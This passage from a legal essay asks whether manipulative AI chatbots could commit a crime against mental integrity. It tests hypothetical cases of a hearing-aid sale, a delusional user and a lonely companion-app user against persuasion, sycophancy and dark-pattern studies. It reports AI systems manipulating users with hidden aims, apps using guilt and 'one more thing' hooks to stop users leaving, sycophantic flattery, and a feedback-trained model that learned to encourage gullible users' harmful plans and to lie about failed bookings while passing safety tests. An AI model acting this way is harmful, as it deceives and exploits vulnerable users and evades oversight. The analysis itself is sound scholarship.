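The legal answer also depends on how the models persuade. In the Science study, models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 under a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average. Appealing to a person's moral values was less effective than the plain instruction, and so was "deep canvassing", a technique that relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

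The contest with the debaters suggests that the number of claims matters most. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as people do, that number dropped to about 12, and the models only drew with the best-coached debaters.

Raters in the Science study judged 19% of the models' claims inaccurate, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Falsehood does not seem to explain the persuasion, though, because telling a model to invent its evidence did not make it more persuasive. In the later experiments, true and false claims were about equally persuasive, and listeners could hardly tell them apart.

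A listener who believes a false claim has still examined it and reached the wrong conclusion, so deception alone does not show that she lost control. The prosecution has a better argument in the speed of the claims, because nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. The researchers also suggest that the models' long, fast messages may leave people less opportunity to think of objections. But opinions formed with little thought usually fade quickly, and at least as large a share of the models' initial effect lasted as of human persuaders', so it is less likely that the number and speed of the claims simply overwhelmed people.

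Facts matter less when the aim is action. In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, the least of eight strategies. The most effective strategy, which raised it by 23.7 points, let the model combine everything, including emotional appeals, anticipated regret and small commitments that led to larger ones. But the range is narrow, and even supplying facts worked fairly well.

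When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use openly manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies on public policy used them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions were often equally successful. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's beliefs, while maligning other groups and making people doubt their surroundings correlated with more. The tactics may not have caused these differences.

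In a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about money or relationships. In the relationship dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to an agent with a hidden aim, against 12.8% with a neutral agent. When the agent with a hidden aim was also given a set of psychological tactics, the figure was 41.5%. Most participants said the manipulative agents had been helpful. The researchers had screened out people at risk of distress, so these results may understate the danger to someone like Karl.

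A statute that listed forbidden emotional tactics would therefore miss much of what influences people. A statute that punished influence according to its effect would mostly punish supplying information, which would be absurd even if free speech were not a concern.

### Joan's hearing aid

Salvi and colleagues' experiment is the closest to Joan's case. Their chatbots rarely made anything up. They almost always praised the sponsored books, but the best predictor of a sale was how they treated the alternatives, which they hedged with warnings or described in a few flat words. They also sold more when they tailored the pitch to the reader. The hearing-aid assistant similarly left out the cheaper model and tied the expensive one to Joan's grandchildren.

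Even so, she was reasoning throughout. The risk of isolation is a real reason to buy a hearing aid, and the speech-in-noise test results looked like a reason to buy this particular one. They were a poor reason for her only because the two aids perform alike for mild hearing loss, which the assistant didn't tell her. If she had seen the retailer's fitting guide, she would almost certainly have bought the basic aid. The conversation was not mental interference on Douglas's test, because her choice was sensitive to reasons even though she was missing the most important one.

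The prosecutor has a stronger argument under the hidden-influence test. Joan knew that a shop wanted to sell her something, but she didn't know that it had told the assistant to keep quiet about the cheaper aid and to bring her family into the pitch. Yet a notice saying that the assistant promotes premium products might not have protected her, if she is like the readers who ignored the labels. Telling her that the cheaper aid would work just as well for her probably would have. She was harmed because she didn't know this, and the secrecy of the instructions mattered mainly because it kept her from finding out.

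The 25 minutes of conversation did not wear down Joan's judgement either. She trusts it less now, but only because she later found out what had happened. Two of Keese and Leiser's factors favour the prosecution, since the retailer hid its instructions and knew far more than she did. The other two favour the defence, because choosing between two hearing aids matters to Joan but does not involve a deep conviction, and the influence lasted for one short session. The shop's own figures also suggest that customers could resist the assistant, since 66% of the hearing aids sold were still other models.

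It is fair to say that the retailer manipulated Joan. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes theories that treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. On one of them, this includes getting a person to focus on what matters less to the decision, as the assistant did with Joan. But people can be manipulated and still have control of their minds, and Joan could have asked about cheaper models, slept on the decision or closed the page.

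The prosecutor's best reply is that nobody can examine what they have not been told, so Joan had no control over the one point that mattered. If a court accepted this, an estate agent who kept quiet about damp would be committing an offence against the buyer's mental integrity. The law already has other ways of dealing with misleading omissions, so the retailer should be acquitted on this element.

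The answer would change if the assistant had attacked Joan's judgement itself. Suppose she had asked for time to think, and it had replied that hesitation is often an early sign of dementia, then repeated this whenever she tried to leave. Any doubt she felt would then have seemed like a reason to give in. A court could reasonably find that this undermined her control, even if the sale took only 25 minutes.

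### Karl and Ines

Karl's case is much stronger on this element. Twice he asked whether he was imagining things, as a person in control of his mind should. Both times the assistant told him that the details fitted together, although its only information about the van and the neighbour came from him. He might reasonably have taken its agreement for a second opinion. After ten weeks of this, for two hours a night, he was much less likely to reject the idea by himself. The belief was also central to his life, and Keese and Leiser's last two factors are plainly present. Nobody meant this to happen, and many definitions of manipulation require intent, though Michael Klenk's also covers carelessness. But this element concerns only what happened to Karl's control, and a court could find that the conversations undermined it.

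Ines's case falls between the other two. The farewell replies kept her talking by arousing her curiosity, somewhat as a loot box does, and she did not know their purpose. Eight months is long enough to form a habit. But she read every message and could have put the phone down, and her use of the app might reflect a choice she still endorses. To show that she had lost control, the prosecutor would need evidence that she had tried to cut down and failed, or that she stayed when she wanted to leave. Without such evidence, the stronger charge is that the company exploited the loneliness she disclosed when she signed up.

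## Deciding whether an existing weakness was exploited

Even if Ines kept control of her mind, the company may have exploited the loneliness she already felt when she started using the app. Making money from people who lack something is not in itself exploitation, since opticians earn their living from poor eyesight. But a locksmith who charges a frightened widow five times the normal price for a new lock exploits her. She was afraid before he arrived, his sales talk worked because of her fear, and he gained unfairly as a result. A prosecutor would have to prove all three facts separately, because any of them can be true without the others.

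### Why Ligthart prefers exploitation to manipulation

Ligthart argues in *Enslaving Minds* that exploitation would be a more useful legal concept than manipulation. His subject is the human right to freedom of thought, which most human rights scholars consider absolute, meaning that nothing can justify infringing it. Such a right needs a principle for identifying the few influences on thought that the law should always ban. Ligthart thinks manipulation is a poor candidate because its meaning is too uncertain and human rights law has little experience with it. Philosophers also usually hold that manipulation is sometimes justified, which makes it an unsuitable basis for an absolute ban.

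Exploitation already underlies the international bans on slavery, servitude and human trafficking. Ligthart starts from the philosopher Allen Wood's account, in which an exploiter uses someone's vulnerability as part of a plan to gain some control over them, and benefits from that control. Most philosophers add that the advantage must be unfair. Ligthart identifies the gravest cases using three conditions from Marija Jovanovic's work on modern slavery: the exploiter abuses a vulnerability, gains excessively, and does so over a period of time. He doubts that duration is essential, because secretly giving someone a love-inducing drug even once would seem to violate their freedom of thought.

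The psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones takes a different view in *The Autonomous Mind* (2019), describing the right not to have one's thoughts manipulated as settled law in many countries. Among other cases, he cites Stanley v. Georgia, in which the US Supreme Court held that a state could not forbid a man to keep obscene films at home, because that would let it "control the moral content of a person's thoughts". But the Court was limiting what governments may do, and the passage is about control rather than manipulation. The example therefore supports Ligthart's complaint that writers such as McCarthy-Jones switch from "interference" to "manipulation" without explaining why.

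Only part of Ligthart's argument applies to a criminal offence. An offence, unlike an absolute right, can have exceptions. Breaking a window is normally a crime, but not when someone does it to rescue a child from a fire, and a ban on manipulation could have similar exceptions. His objection about vagueness does apply, and exploitation only partly avoids it. He concedes that international law may still lack a clear definition of exploitation, and that judging whether a gain is excessive means weighing one side's benefits against the other's losses, which he finds awkward for an absolute right. Criminal courts can do this weighing, at least when money is at stake. Germany's usury offence, for example, punishes people who exploit another person's predicament, inexperience or weak will to obtain something grossly out of proportion to what they give in return. It is harder to put a value on hours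 of someone's attention.

The argument also affects consent. Under international law, people cannot validly agree to their own servitude. When states negotiated the UN covenant on civil and political rights, they rejected a proposal to ban only "involuntary" servitude, because nobody should be able to contract into bondage. Ligthart suggests that consent might be just as irrelevant to severe exploitation of a mind. Disregarding consent would go too far for everyday products, since a court could then override adults who knowingly choose a companion app with some drawbacks.

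### When nobody aimed at the vulnerable

Wood's account requires a plan, and a training process doesn't have one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training can still produce a model that treats vulnerable people worse than others. They repeatedly retrained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, to earn thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models.

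In one set of conversations, the model acted as a therapist, and users told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Some users had descriptions implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the therapist, and these users rewarded encouragement. The rest were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or overly dependent, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while still advising everyone else properly. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

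Standard safety tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem, because the model trained with 2% gullible users scored no worse on them than the original. Mixing in safety examples made little difference, even at up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some situations but backfired in others. In a separate scenario about travel bookings, the model trained without filtering learned to lie when a booking failed, while the one trained with filtering learned to talk users out of travelling.

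No real person took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected problems. The experiment shows that training a model on ratings can lead it to single out susceptible users, but not that any company's product does so. OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025 later confirmed part of the danger outside the laboratory, but the company's explanation was about the model's behaviour towards users in general.

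The model that Williams and colleagues trained meets two of the three conditions for exploitation. Its simulated users already had a weakness, and it treated them differently because of it. The third condition, a person who uses the weakness for gain, is missing. Suppose a pharmacy's pricing software learns that parents of sick children will pay more at night, and raises the price of fever medicine after ten o'clock. The parents are overpaying, but it would be odd to say that the pharmacist is exploiting them if he doesn't know about the increase. Once he sees the figures and keeps the software running for the extra income, he is exploiting them, even though he didn't write the rule.

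Exploitation can therefore cover a system that nobody aimed at vulnerable people, but only once someone recognises what it does and keeps the benefit. If a legislature dropped this requirement, the offence would apply to any profitable product that happened to harm vulnerable people more than others, and would punish carelessness as exploitation.

### Who counts as weak

Ligthart counts biases and mental shortcuts among the vulnerabilities that people can exploit, and he quotes the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that even a passing state of joy or grief is exploitable. Everyone has biases, so if they count as weaknesses, nearly all advertising exploits one, and a prosecutor would have nothing left to prove on this point.

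A closed list of vulnerabilities has the opposite fault, because it can leave out people who need protection. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans exploiting vulnerabilities only if they come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at SciencesPo in Paris, and BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, object that this leaves out loneliness and grief, although lonely people are among the most obvious customers for an AI companion. A list of medical diagnoses would also leave out Ines, and would leave out Karl until he reached hospital.

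EU consumer law offers a better starting point because it refers to people who are particularly vulnerable to the practice in question. Under that approach, whether someone has a relevant weakness depends on the kind of influence used. A widower may judge a mortgage offer as well as anyone, yet be far more susceptible than most people to a chatbot that imitates his late wife. Loneliness should likewise count only if it made the user markedly more susceptible than most adults to the particular influence used.

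The weakness must also predate the contact. If a companion app makes a contented person dependent on it, the dependence may show that the app undermined her control, but it does not count as an existing weakness. The accused must have been able to recognise the weakness, since nobody can plan to use something they could not have noticed.

This test still leaves courts with a question of degree. It could also lead companies to stop asking users whether they are lonely, which would protect only the companies. They might also turn lonely people away, even though De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, cite their own earlier research in which such apps relieved loneliness.

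### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

That paper is mainly about what happens when a user tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. Some suggested the user was leaving too soon, for example, while others hinted at something the user would miss or implied that leaving would hurt the companion.

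The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such reply in 200 attempts. A public benefit corporation runs Flourish to support users' well-being, and unlike the other apps, Flourish sold no premium extras at the time.

These figures show that the tactics are common, but they provide little evidence about whether the apps exploited an existing weakness. The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations, so the apps had only a few casual messages from which to infer the user's state of mind. The apps most likely send similar emotional replies to everyone.

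To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built their own AI companion and had 1,161 US adults chat with it for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it begged them not to leave because it needed them, they sent 0.93 messages. Curiosity helped explain why the "one more thing" reply worked, but enjoyment did not. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, that reply was just as effective after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one.

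The participants were ordinary adults, not selected for loneliness, which makes exploitation harder for the prosecution to prove. If a trick works on most people after five minutes, its success with a lonely person doesn't show that it exploited her loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues leave open how such replies affect people who rely on a companion, but suggest that appeals to guilt could be more effective in a long, intimate relationship than in a single session with a stranger. They also don't know whether designers wrote the tactics into the apps or training produced them.

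### Whether products single out vulnerable users

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) looked at manipulative design more broadly in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group. Dark patterns are deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. They reviewed hundreds of existing classifications of such designs, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in current products. They identified 37 patterns in five groups, which cover data collection, misleading information, engagement, false emotional connection and pressure to spend money.

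One pattern, "Targeting Users when Vulnerable", means using a person's emotional vulnerability to benefit the platform, for instance by showing them an advertisement when they are easily swayed. This is almost exactly what a prosecutor would allege. The researchers say they "do not have evidence of companies using this tactic". Their method could not have measured how common it is, because they classified designs and did not survey companies' conduct. They warn that a model trained for engagement could end up drawing on users' most intimate disclosures to keep them talking.

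Joshi and colleagues also accept that a dark pattern can emerge from a model without anyone intending it. But they point out that some platforms show patterns that others don't, which suggests that design choices often contribute. The contrast between Flourish and PolyBuzz supports this. It shows that a company could have built a companion app without the emotional replies, but not that PolyBuzz's staff wanted them.

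SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tried to observe directly how AI apps treat vulnerable users. Over six weeks between December 2025 and January 2026, testers played three fictional users in conversations of about half an hour. The users were a man looking for a virtual girlfriend on Replika, a woman asking Character.AI for advice about her mental health and a violent relationship, and a minor using Snapchat's My AI. Each character used only one app, and nobody played a comparable user without a vulnerability, so the tests can't show whether the apps would have treated a less vulnerable person differently.

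When testers hinted during a chat that they were younger than they had declared, Replika asked them to confirm that they were over 18, while Character.AI and My AI carried on as before. An app that can react to a hint about age could probably also react to one about loneliness. Its makers can decide whether it then responds more cautiously or does more to keep the user talking.

### Ines's loneliness

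Before Ines exchanged any messages with her companion, she told the company that she often felt lonely. The weakness therefore already existed, and the company had a record of it. The prosecutor must still show that loneliness made her markedly more susceptible to the farewell reply. The analysts' finding that this reply worked best on users who had ticked the loneliness box does not settle the matter.

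Suppose a quarter of users had ticked the box, and the reply kept 40% of them talking, against 28% of everyone else. That gap alone would not show that the reply exploited loneliness, because lonely people may be more likely to stay whatever the app says. If the plain good night kept 20% of the lonely users and 8% of the others, the new reply added 20 percentage points in both groups, so loneliness did not increase its effect.

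The same overall results could also come from a very different pattern. Suppose the plain good night kept 11% of each group, while the new reply kept 55% of the lonely users and 23% of the others. The new reply would have added 44 points among the lonely users and 12 among the others. Both sets of figures fit the company's totals of 11% and 31%, so the court would need the full breakdown by group. It would also need Ines's own chat records, because a pattern across thousands of users doesn't prove what happened to one of them.

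A person can exploit a weakness without choosing the victims, so the company may have exploited Ines's loneliness even though, as the defence will point out, every user got the same reply. A swindler who posts the same fake lottery letter to every house in a town, expecting mainly confused people to answer, exploits their confusion even though he doesn't know which houses they live in. The company did something similar if its managers understood from the analysts' report that the reply worked because users were lonely, and kept it as the default to benefit from this.

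It is harder to say whether the company gained unfairly. Ligthart gives a highly addictive online game that harms its players' minds and finances as a clear example of excessive gain. His example at the other end is technology that uses people's weaknesses to help them stop smoking. Ines's companion shares features with both. It got her through the winter, and a company may fairly earn money from that.

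The farewell reply is different because the company could have provided all the companionship without it. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a very similar reply kept people in the conversation without making them expect to enjoy it more. Longer use helps companion apps earn money through subscriptions, purchases or advertising, but it harmed Ines, partly through lost sleep. Complaints would probably not correct this imbalance. When 1,137 people read sample farewells, they rated the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to give up the app.

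Ines's wish to keep her companion doesn't excuse the company either. In a servitude case, the court would declare her consent irrelevant, but it need not do so here because she never consented to the hidden purpose of the farewells.

If the figures show that the reply had a much larger effect on lonely users, and Ines's own records fit that pattern, a court could reasonably find that the company exploited her loneliness. If the reply worked equally well on everyone, the company used ordinary human curiosity to keep her online and should be acquitted on this element.

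### Karl's suspicions

Karl was sleeping badly and suspected his former colleagues before the March update, so he had a weakness before the updated model began to influence him. A weakness doesn't require a diagnosis. The assistant also responded to the weakness by confirming his suspicions.

But probably nobody used his condition for gain. For the first few weeks, nobody at the developer seems to have known that the update was feeding users' suspicions. Managers left it in place for about five weeks after the complaints reached them. If they did so because its popularity was good for business, they were in much the same position as the pharmacist who has seen his night-time prices. If they were merely slow to finish their review, they left a dangerous product in use, which is a serious failure but not exploitation. The prosecutor would do better to argue that the conversations undermined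 Karl's control.

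## Proving that the assistant caused the mental change

Karl already suspected his former colleagues in February, a month before the update. Even if a prosecutor proves that the assistant undermined his mental control, the defence can dispute factual causation by arguing that he was already becoming ill and would have ended up in hospital anyway. If the prosecutor wins that dispute, the defence can still dispute legal causation by arguing that Karl's own free choices broke the link between the update and his illness.

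### Whether it would have happened anyway

The accused's conduct doesn't have to be the only cause. Suppose a speeding driver hits a cyclist riding without lights. If the collision would not have happened without both the speeding and the missing lights, both people caused it. Karl's insomnia and job loss therefore don't rule out a conviction, but the prosecutor must show that they would not have caused the mental change by themselves.

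Prosecutors must show more than that the accused made the result more likely. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who died with several drugs in his body. A federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the drug. An expert testified that Banka would have been much less likely to die without the heroin, but could not say that he would have lived. All nine justices held that this did not justify the longer sentence. Justice Scalia asked whether it would be enough if a drug made death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%, and concluded that such uncertainty was incompatible with proof beyond reasonable doubt. According to SCOTUSblog's *Burrage v. United States*, the holding leaves open only cases in which the drug alone would have been enough to cause the death.

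In a prosecution, the court has to ask what would have happened without the accused's conduct, not without the whole product. If the prosecutor blames the developer of Karl's assistant for releasing the update, the court asks what would have happened if Karl had kept talking to the previous version. If the prosecutor blames the managers for leaving the update in place after the complaints, the court asks what would have happened if Karl had got the old version back in the fourth week, after about a month of flattery.

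The second charge, in which the managers knew about the danger, is harder to prove. They withdrew the update in the ninth week and Karl broke down in the tenth, so the defence can argue that withdrawing it made no difference. The prosecutor can reply that five extra weeks had strengthened the belief, and that the memory feature kept bringing it up. Either argument could be right.

### Whether the user's own choice breaks the chain

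In English law, a victim's act breaks the chain of causation only if it is "free, deliberate and informed". The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Field 2026 EWCA Crim 413 press summary* (2026) takes this test from *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, a 2007 House of Lords decision. The judges in that case held that someone who supplies a dangerous drug is "never" guilty of manslaughter if the buyer, a fully informed and responsible adult, takes it voluntarily and dies.

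Deception may make a choice uninformed. In the case against Benjamin Field, prosecutors argued that Peter Farquhar's decision to drink whisky before his death was not informed, because he did not know a crucial fact about the person he was drinking with. Ines's prosecutor could similarly argue that she did not know why her companion always had one more thing to share. A sensible limit is that the hidden fact must be one that would have changed the decision. Otherwise, every hidden motive would make a choice uninformed, and no customer's choice would count as her own. What the assistant hid from Joan meets that condition, but it is much less clear that Ines would have closed the app if she had known about the company's test.

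The proposed offence requires a change in the victim's mind rather than a death. This helps the prosecution, because what the victim does after that change cannot break the chain of causation, as it might in a homicide case. Karl's decision to barricade himself in his flat is evidence of his illness, not a cause of it. The choices that matter to causation are the ones he made earlier, above all his decision to keep talking to the assistant every night.

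If the assistant had already undermined Karl's control, his later choices were not fully free, and the evidence for one element also supports the other. This argument is weaker for exploitation, because a person whose weakness is exploited may still be in full control of her mind, and a court cannot easily disregard her decision to stay. The defence therefore has a stronger argument from free choice in Ines's case than in Karl's.

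### Two deaths after text messages

Courts have already had to decide whether words sent by phone caused what the recipient did next. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. Her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, killed himself in his truck in July 2014, when she was 17 and he was 18. He had attempted suicide several times before. Carter at first urged him to get professional help, but later she helped him plan his death, scolded him for putting it off and made him promise to go through with it.

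The trial judge found that Carter's conduct over the last two weeks was reckless but did not cause Roy's death. Roy had researched, prepared and begun the attempt himself. When he became frightened and got out of the truck, he broke what the judge called the "chain of self-causation". Carter, who was on the phone, told him to get back in. The judge found that this instruction caused his death, and the higher court understood him to mean that she had overpowered Roy's will. The higher court added that her recklessness was "not a close question" and that the difficult issue was causation.

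Karl's ten weeks look more like the two weeks of messages than like Carter's final instruction. But he too began to turn back, twice, when he asked whether he was imagining things. A prosecutor would do well to build the case around the assistant's replies to those questions. However, the replies were far milder than Carter's instruction, and Karl might have dismissed a more sceptical answer, just as he objected when the assistant suggested a doctor.

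In a later case, Boston prosecutors relied on a whole course of messages. According to the Suffolk County District Attorney's *Young Woman Pleads Guilty to Manslaughter for her Role in Boyfriend’s Suicide* (2021), Inyoung You sent her boyfriend Alexander Urtula 47,130 messages in less than two months and repeatedly told him to kill himself. The prosecutors had his medical records, his journals and the testimony of family and friends to show that his suicidal thoughts began only because of her abuse. She admitted that the abuse had directly contributed to his death and received a suspended sentence. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether the messages caused his death.

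That kind of before-and-after evidence would be less helpful to the prosecutor in Karl's case, because Karl's brother would have to testify that the suspicions started in February. It would still show that Karl had no psychiatric diagnosis before the update and was in hospital soon after it.

### What is different about a chatbot

Carter and You wrote their own messages to people they knew well. Nobody at the company that developed Karl's assistant wrote or read its replies to him, and those replies depended heavily on what he typed. He chose the subject, supplied all the facts about the van and the neighbour, and came back every night. The defence will say that he talked himself into the delusion and that the assistant only repeated his own ideas back to him. But fraudsters also adapt their stories to what their victims tell them, and courts don't treat the victims as the authors of the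 fraud. Karl also didn't choose to have his questions answered by a model trained to agree with him.

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) compare chatbots with novels and video games, whose creators also influence people they never meet. They argue that AI companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, even without perfect control over the output, because the companies keep some control after release and can monitor how people use their products. This is a good answer to a company that blames the model, but it does not prove that the model's replies caused the mental change in a particular user, which a criminal court has to establish.

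A language model also usually chooses each fragment of text partly at random from the likelier options, so the same question can get different answers. There may therefore be no definite answer to how the old version would have replied to Karl. An expert could give each version his exact words a thousand times and find, say, that the old one encouraged his suspicions in 200 replies and the new one in 800. The court would then know how much the update changed the chance of a bad reply, but not how a better reply would have affected Karl.

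This becomes harder as the conversation goes on. A different first reply would have led Karl to write a different second message, and after a few exchanges the replay would have little in common with the real conversation. Experts could have another model play Karl, but its replies would be guesses at how a man in an unusual state of mind would react.

Because the harm built up gradually, Karl would probably have become just as ill if the assistant had left out any single reply, so no single reply passes the test for factual causation. Courts can avoid this problem by asking what would have happened without the whole series, because the accused's decision affected every reply.

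### An experiment with agreeable replies

Randomly assigning people to different chatbots is the best way to separate a chatbot's influence from everything else in a person's life, because it makes the groups alike on average in all other respects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues did this with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Science, 2026).

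Before the experiments, they measured how readily 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or proposed to do. They used three kinds of text:

- 3,027 general requests for advice;
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people ask whether they have behaved badly, all from cases where readers had voted that they had;
- 6,560 statements describing possibly harmful acts, including deception and illegal conduct.

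In an example from the study reported by The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was acceptable. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues' best-known figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. It measures the replies, not their effect on anyone. It also appears to be an average difference in percentage points. On general advice, humans endorsed 39% of the actions and the models' rate was 48 points higher, so the models would have endorsed about 87%, more than twice the human rate. The models also endorsed 51% of the actions that Reddit readers had condemned, and 47% of those in the statements about harmful acts.

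In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical model over eight rounds. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about half a point lower. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

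People also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. In one of the experiments with imagined dilemmas, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the advice and others that an AI had. People thought less of the advice if they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

Participants were randomly assigned to the models, so the difference between the models caused these effects. This is stronger evidence of causation than any survey can offer. But a half-point difference in reluctance to apologise is far less serious than a delusional disorder, and the researchers did not follow participants over months of use.

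Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, accepts that the experiments measured something real but objects to the conclusion that sycophancy is harmful, arguing that a chatbot's effect on someone's life depends on what it replaces. The 49% figure compares chatbots with strangers on the internet and advice columnists, but most people with a problem would otherwise talk to a partner or a friend, who might take their side even more readily. In the live chats, the comparison was with a model told to consider the user's actions "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people would otherwise have consulted anything like that.

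Tappin is right about the effect of chatbots on society, but a criminal court needs to compare the update with what Karl would have used if the developer hadn't released it. Whether his brother would also have humoured him matters only if Karl would have turned to him instead. Karl was already using the assistant, so he would more likely have gone on talking to the previous version. The study by Cheng and colleagues doesn't provide this comparison. Its critical model was probably much harsher than an ordinary assistant, and it had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results make it credible that an agreeable model can strengthen a user's belief that he is right, but a court can't use them to determine how much one update added.

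### Lonely people and AI friends

Without random assignment, it is easy to mistake existing differences between users and non-users of a product for effects of using it. The Gallup survey found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but the loneliness could have led to that use or resulted from it. Gault quotes the researchers as adding that other circumstances may account for both. For example, young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship.

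An invented example shows how large the misleading effect can be. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 young people are lonely and that AI companions have no effect on loneliness. Half of the lonely people use one, as do a quarter of the other 800. Then 100 of the 300 users (33%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14%). Users are 2.3 times as likely to be lonely, although the companions have not made anybody lonelier.

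Companions look better in experiments, at least in the short term. Tappin describes one in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Both kinds of conversation reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities did not reduce it. But the researchers did not compare the chatbot with time spent with friends, which is what Ines gave up.

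Over longer periods the evidence is less encouraging. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) reports a study that followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) answers "a pretty clear no" to whether talking to a chatbot made people less lonely. The researchers recorded major life events, which helps separate the effect of the chatbot from that of a bereavement or a move. Such studies can show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, but they can't rule out every other cause. While Ines was using the app, one of her two climbing friends moved away, which might have made her both lonelier and keener to talk to her companion.

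### From relative risk to one user

Suppose that researchers did manage to compare similar groups. Out of 100,000 people using an assistant's old version, 10 develop a delusional disorder within a year, and out of 100,000 using the new version, 20 do. The relative risk, which is how many times more common the outcome is in the second group, is 2. About 10 of the 20 would have become ill anyway, so the other half would have escaped. If RR stands for the relative risk, the general formula is:

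Share of harmed users who would have escaped harm = (RR − 1) / RR

The share of cases among users that is attributable to the assistant is 33% at a relative risk of 1.5, 50% at 2 and 90% at 10. In a civil trial, where "more likely than not" is enough, a claimant might win with a relative risk above 2 if nothing else distinguished them from the group.

The formula assumes that the groups are comparable and that the product protects nobody. The groups in the invented loneliness example aren't comparable, so the formula would attribute 57% of the users' loneliness to a product that caused none of it. The formula would also be wrong if the new version had protected 5 of the 10 people who would otherwise have become ill. It must then have made 15 others ill to reach 20 cases, so the true share would be 75% rather than the 50% the formula gives.

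The company in Ines's case has unusually good figures because it assigned its farewell replies at random. Of the users who got the winning reply, 31% sent another message within ten minutes, against 11% of those who got the plain one, a relative risk of 2.8. If the winning reply drove nobody away, about 65% of the users who stayed after getting it would otherwise have left. But the experiment measured only whether people kept messaging, and the company collected no comparable data on sleep, low mood or lost friendships.

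There is no reliable relative risk for severe illness, partly because nobody knows how common such cases are. Even a relative risk of 10 might not be enough for a conviction. If prosecutors relied on that figure alone, on average one in ten of the illnesses they blamed on a company would have happened anyway, and the statistics could not show which. Courts don't define reasonable doubt as a percentage, but a one-in-ten chance that the accused made no difference is hard to dismiss without evidence about the individual.

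An average can also be wrong for the person in the case. Suppose that 10,000 people use the new version, including 100 who already have early signs of a delusion. Under the old version, 30 of those 100 would have become ill, along with 15 of the other 9,900. Under the new version, 45 people in each group become ill. The relative risk is 2 overall, but 1.5 for people with early signs and 3 for everyone else. Karl had early signs, so the relevant share for him is 33% rather than 50%.

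The formula can also understate the prosecution's case. If Karl would have become ill in November but the update made him ill in May, a study covering the whole year would count him among those who would have fallen ill anyway. In homicide cases, a person who hastens a death has caused it. A court could reasonably apply the same rule to bringing on an illness months early or making it much worse.

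### The evidence a prosecutor would need

Chatbot cases do have one advantage over most disputes about influence, which is that the conversation leaves a record. In Carter's trial, the court had what was apparently the couple's entire text history but no recording of the decisive calls, and had to rely on what she later told a friend. An AI company may have every word. The most useful evidence would be:

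- the complete conversations with their dates and times, including deleted ones, and whatever the memory feature had stored about the user;
- the model version, system prompt and settings behind each reply, with working copies of the versions before and after the change;
- replays of the most important exchanges, repeated many times on both versions, with the real conversation history up to that point;
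- the company's own experiments, broken down by type of user and covering what happened to people afterwards;
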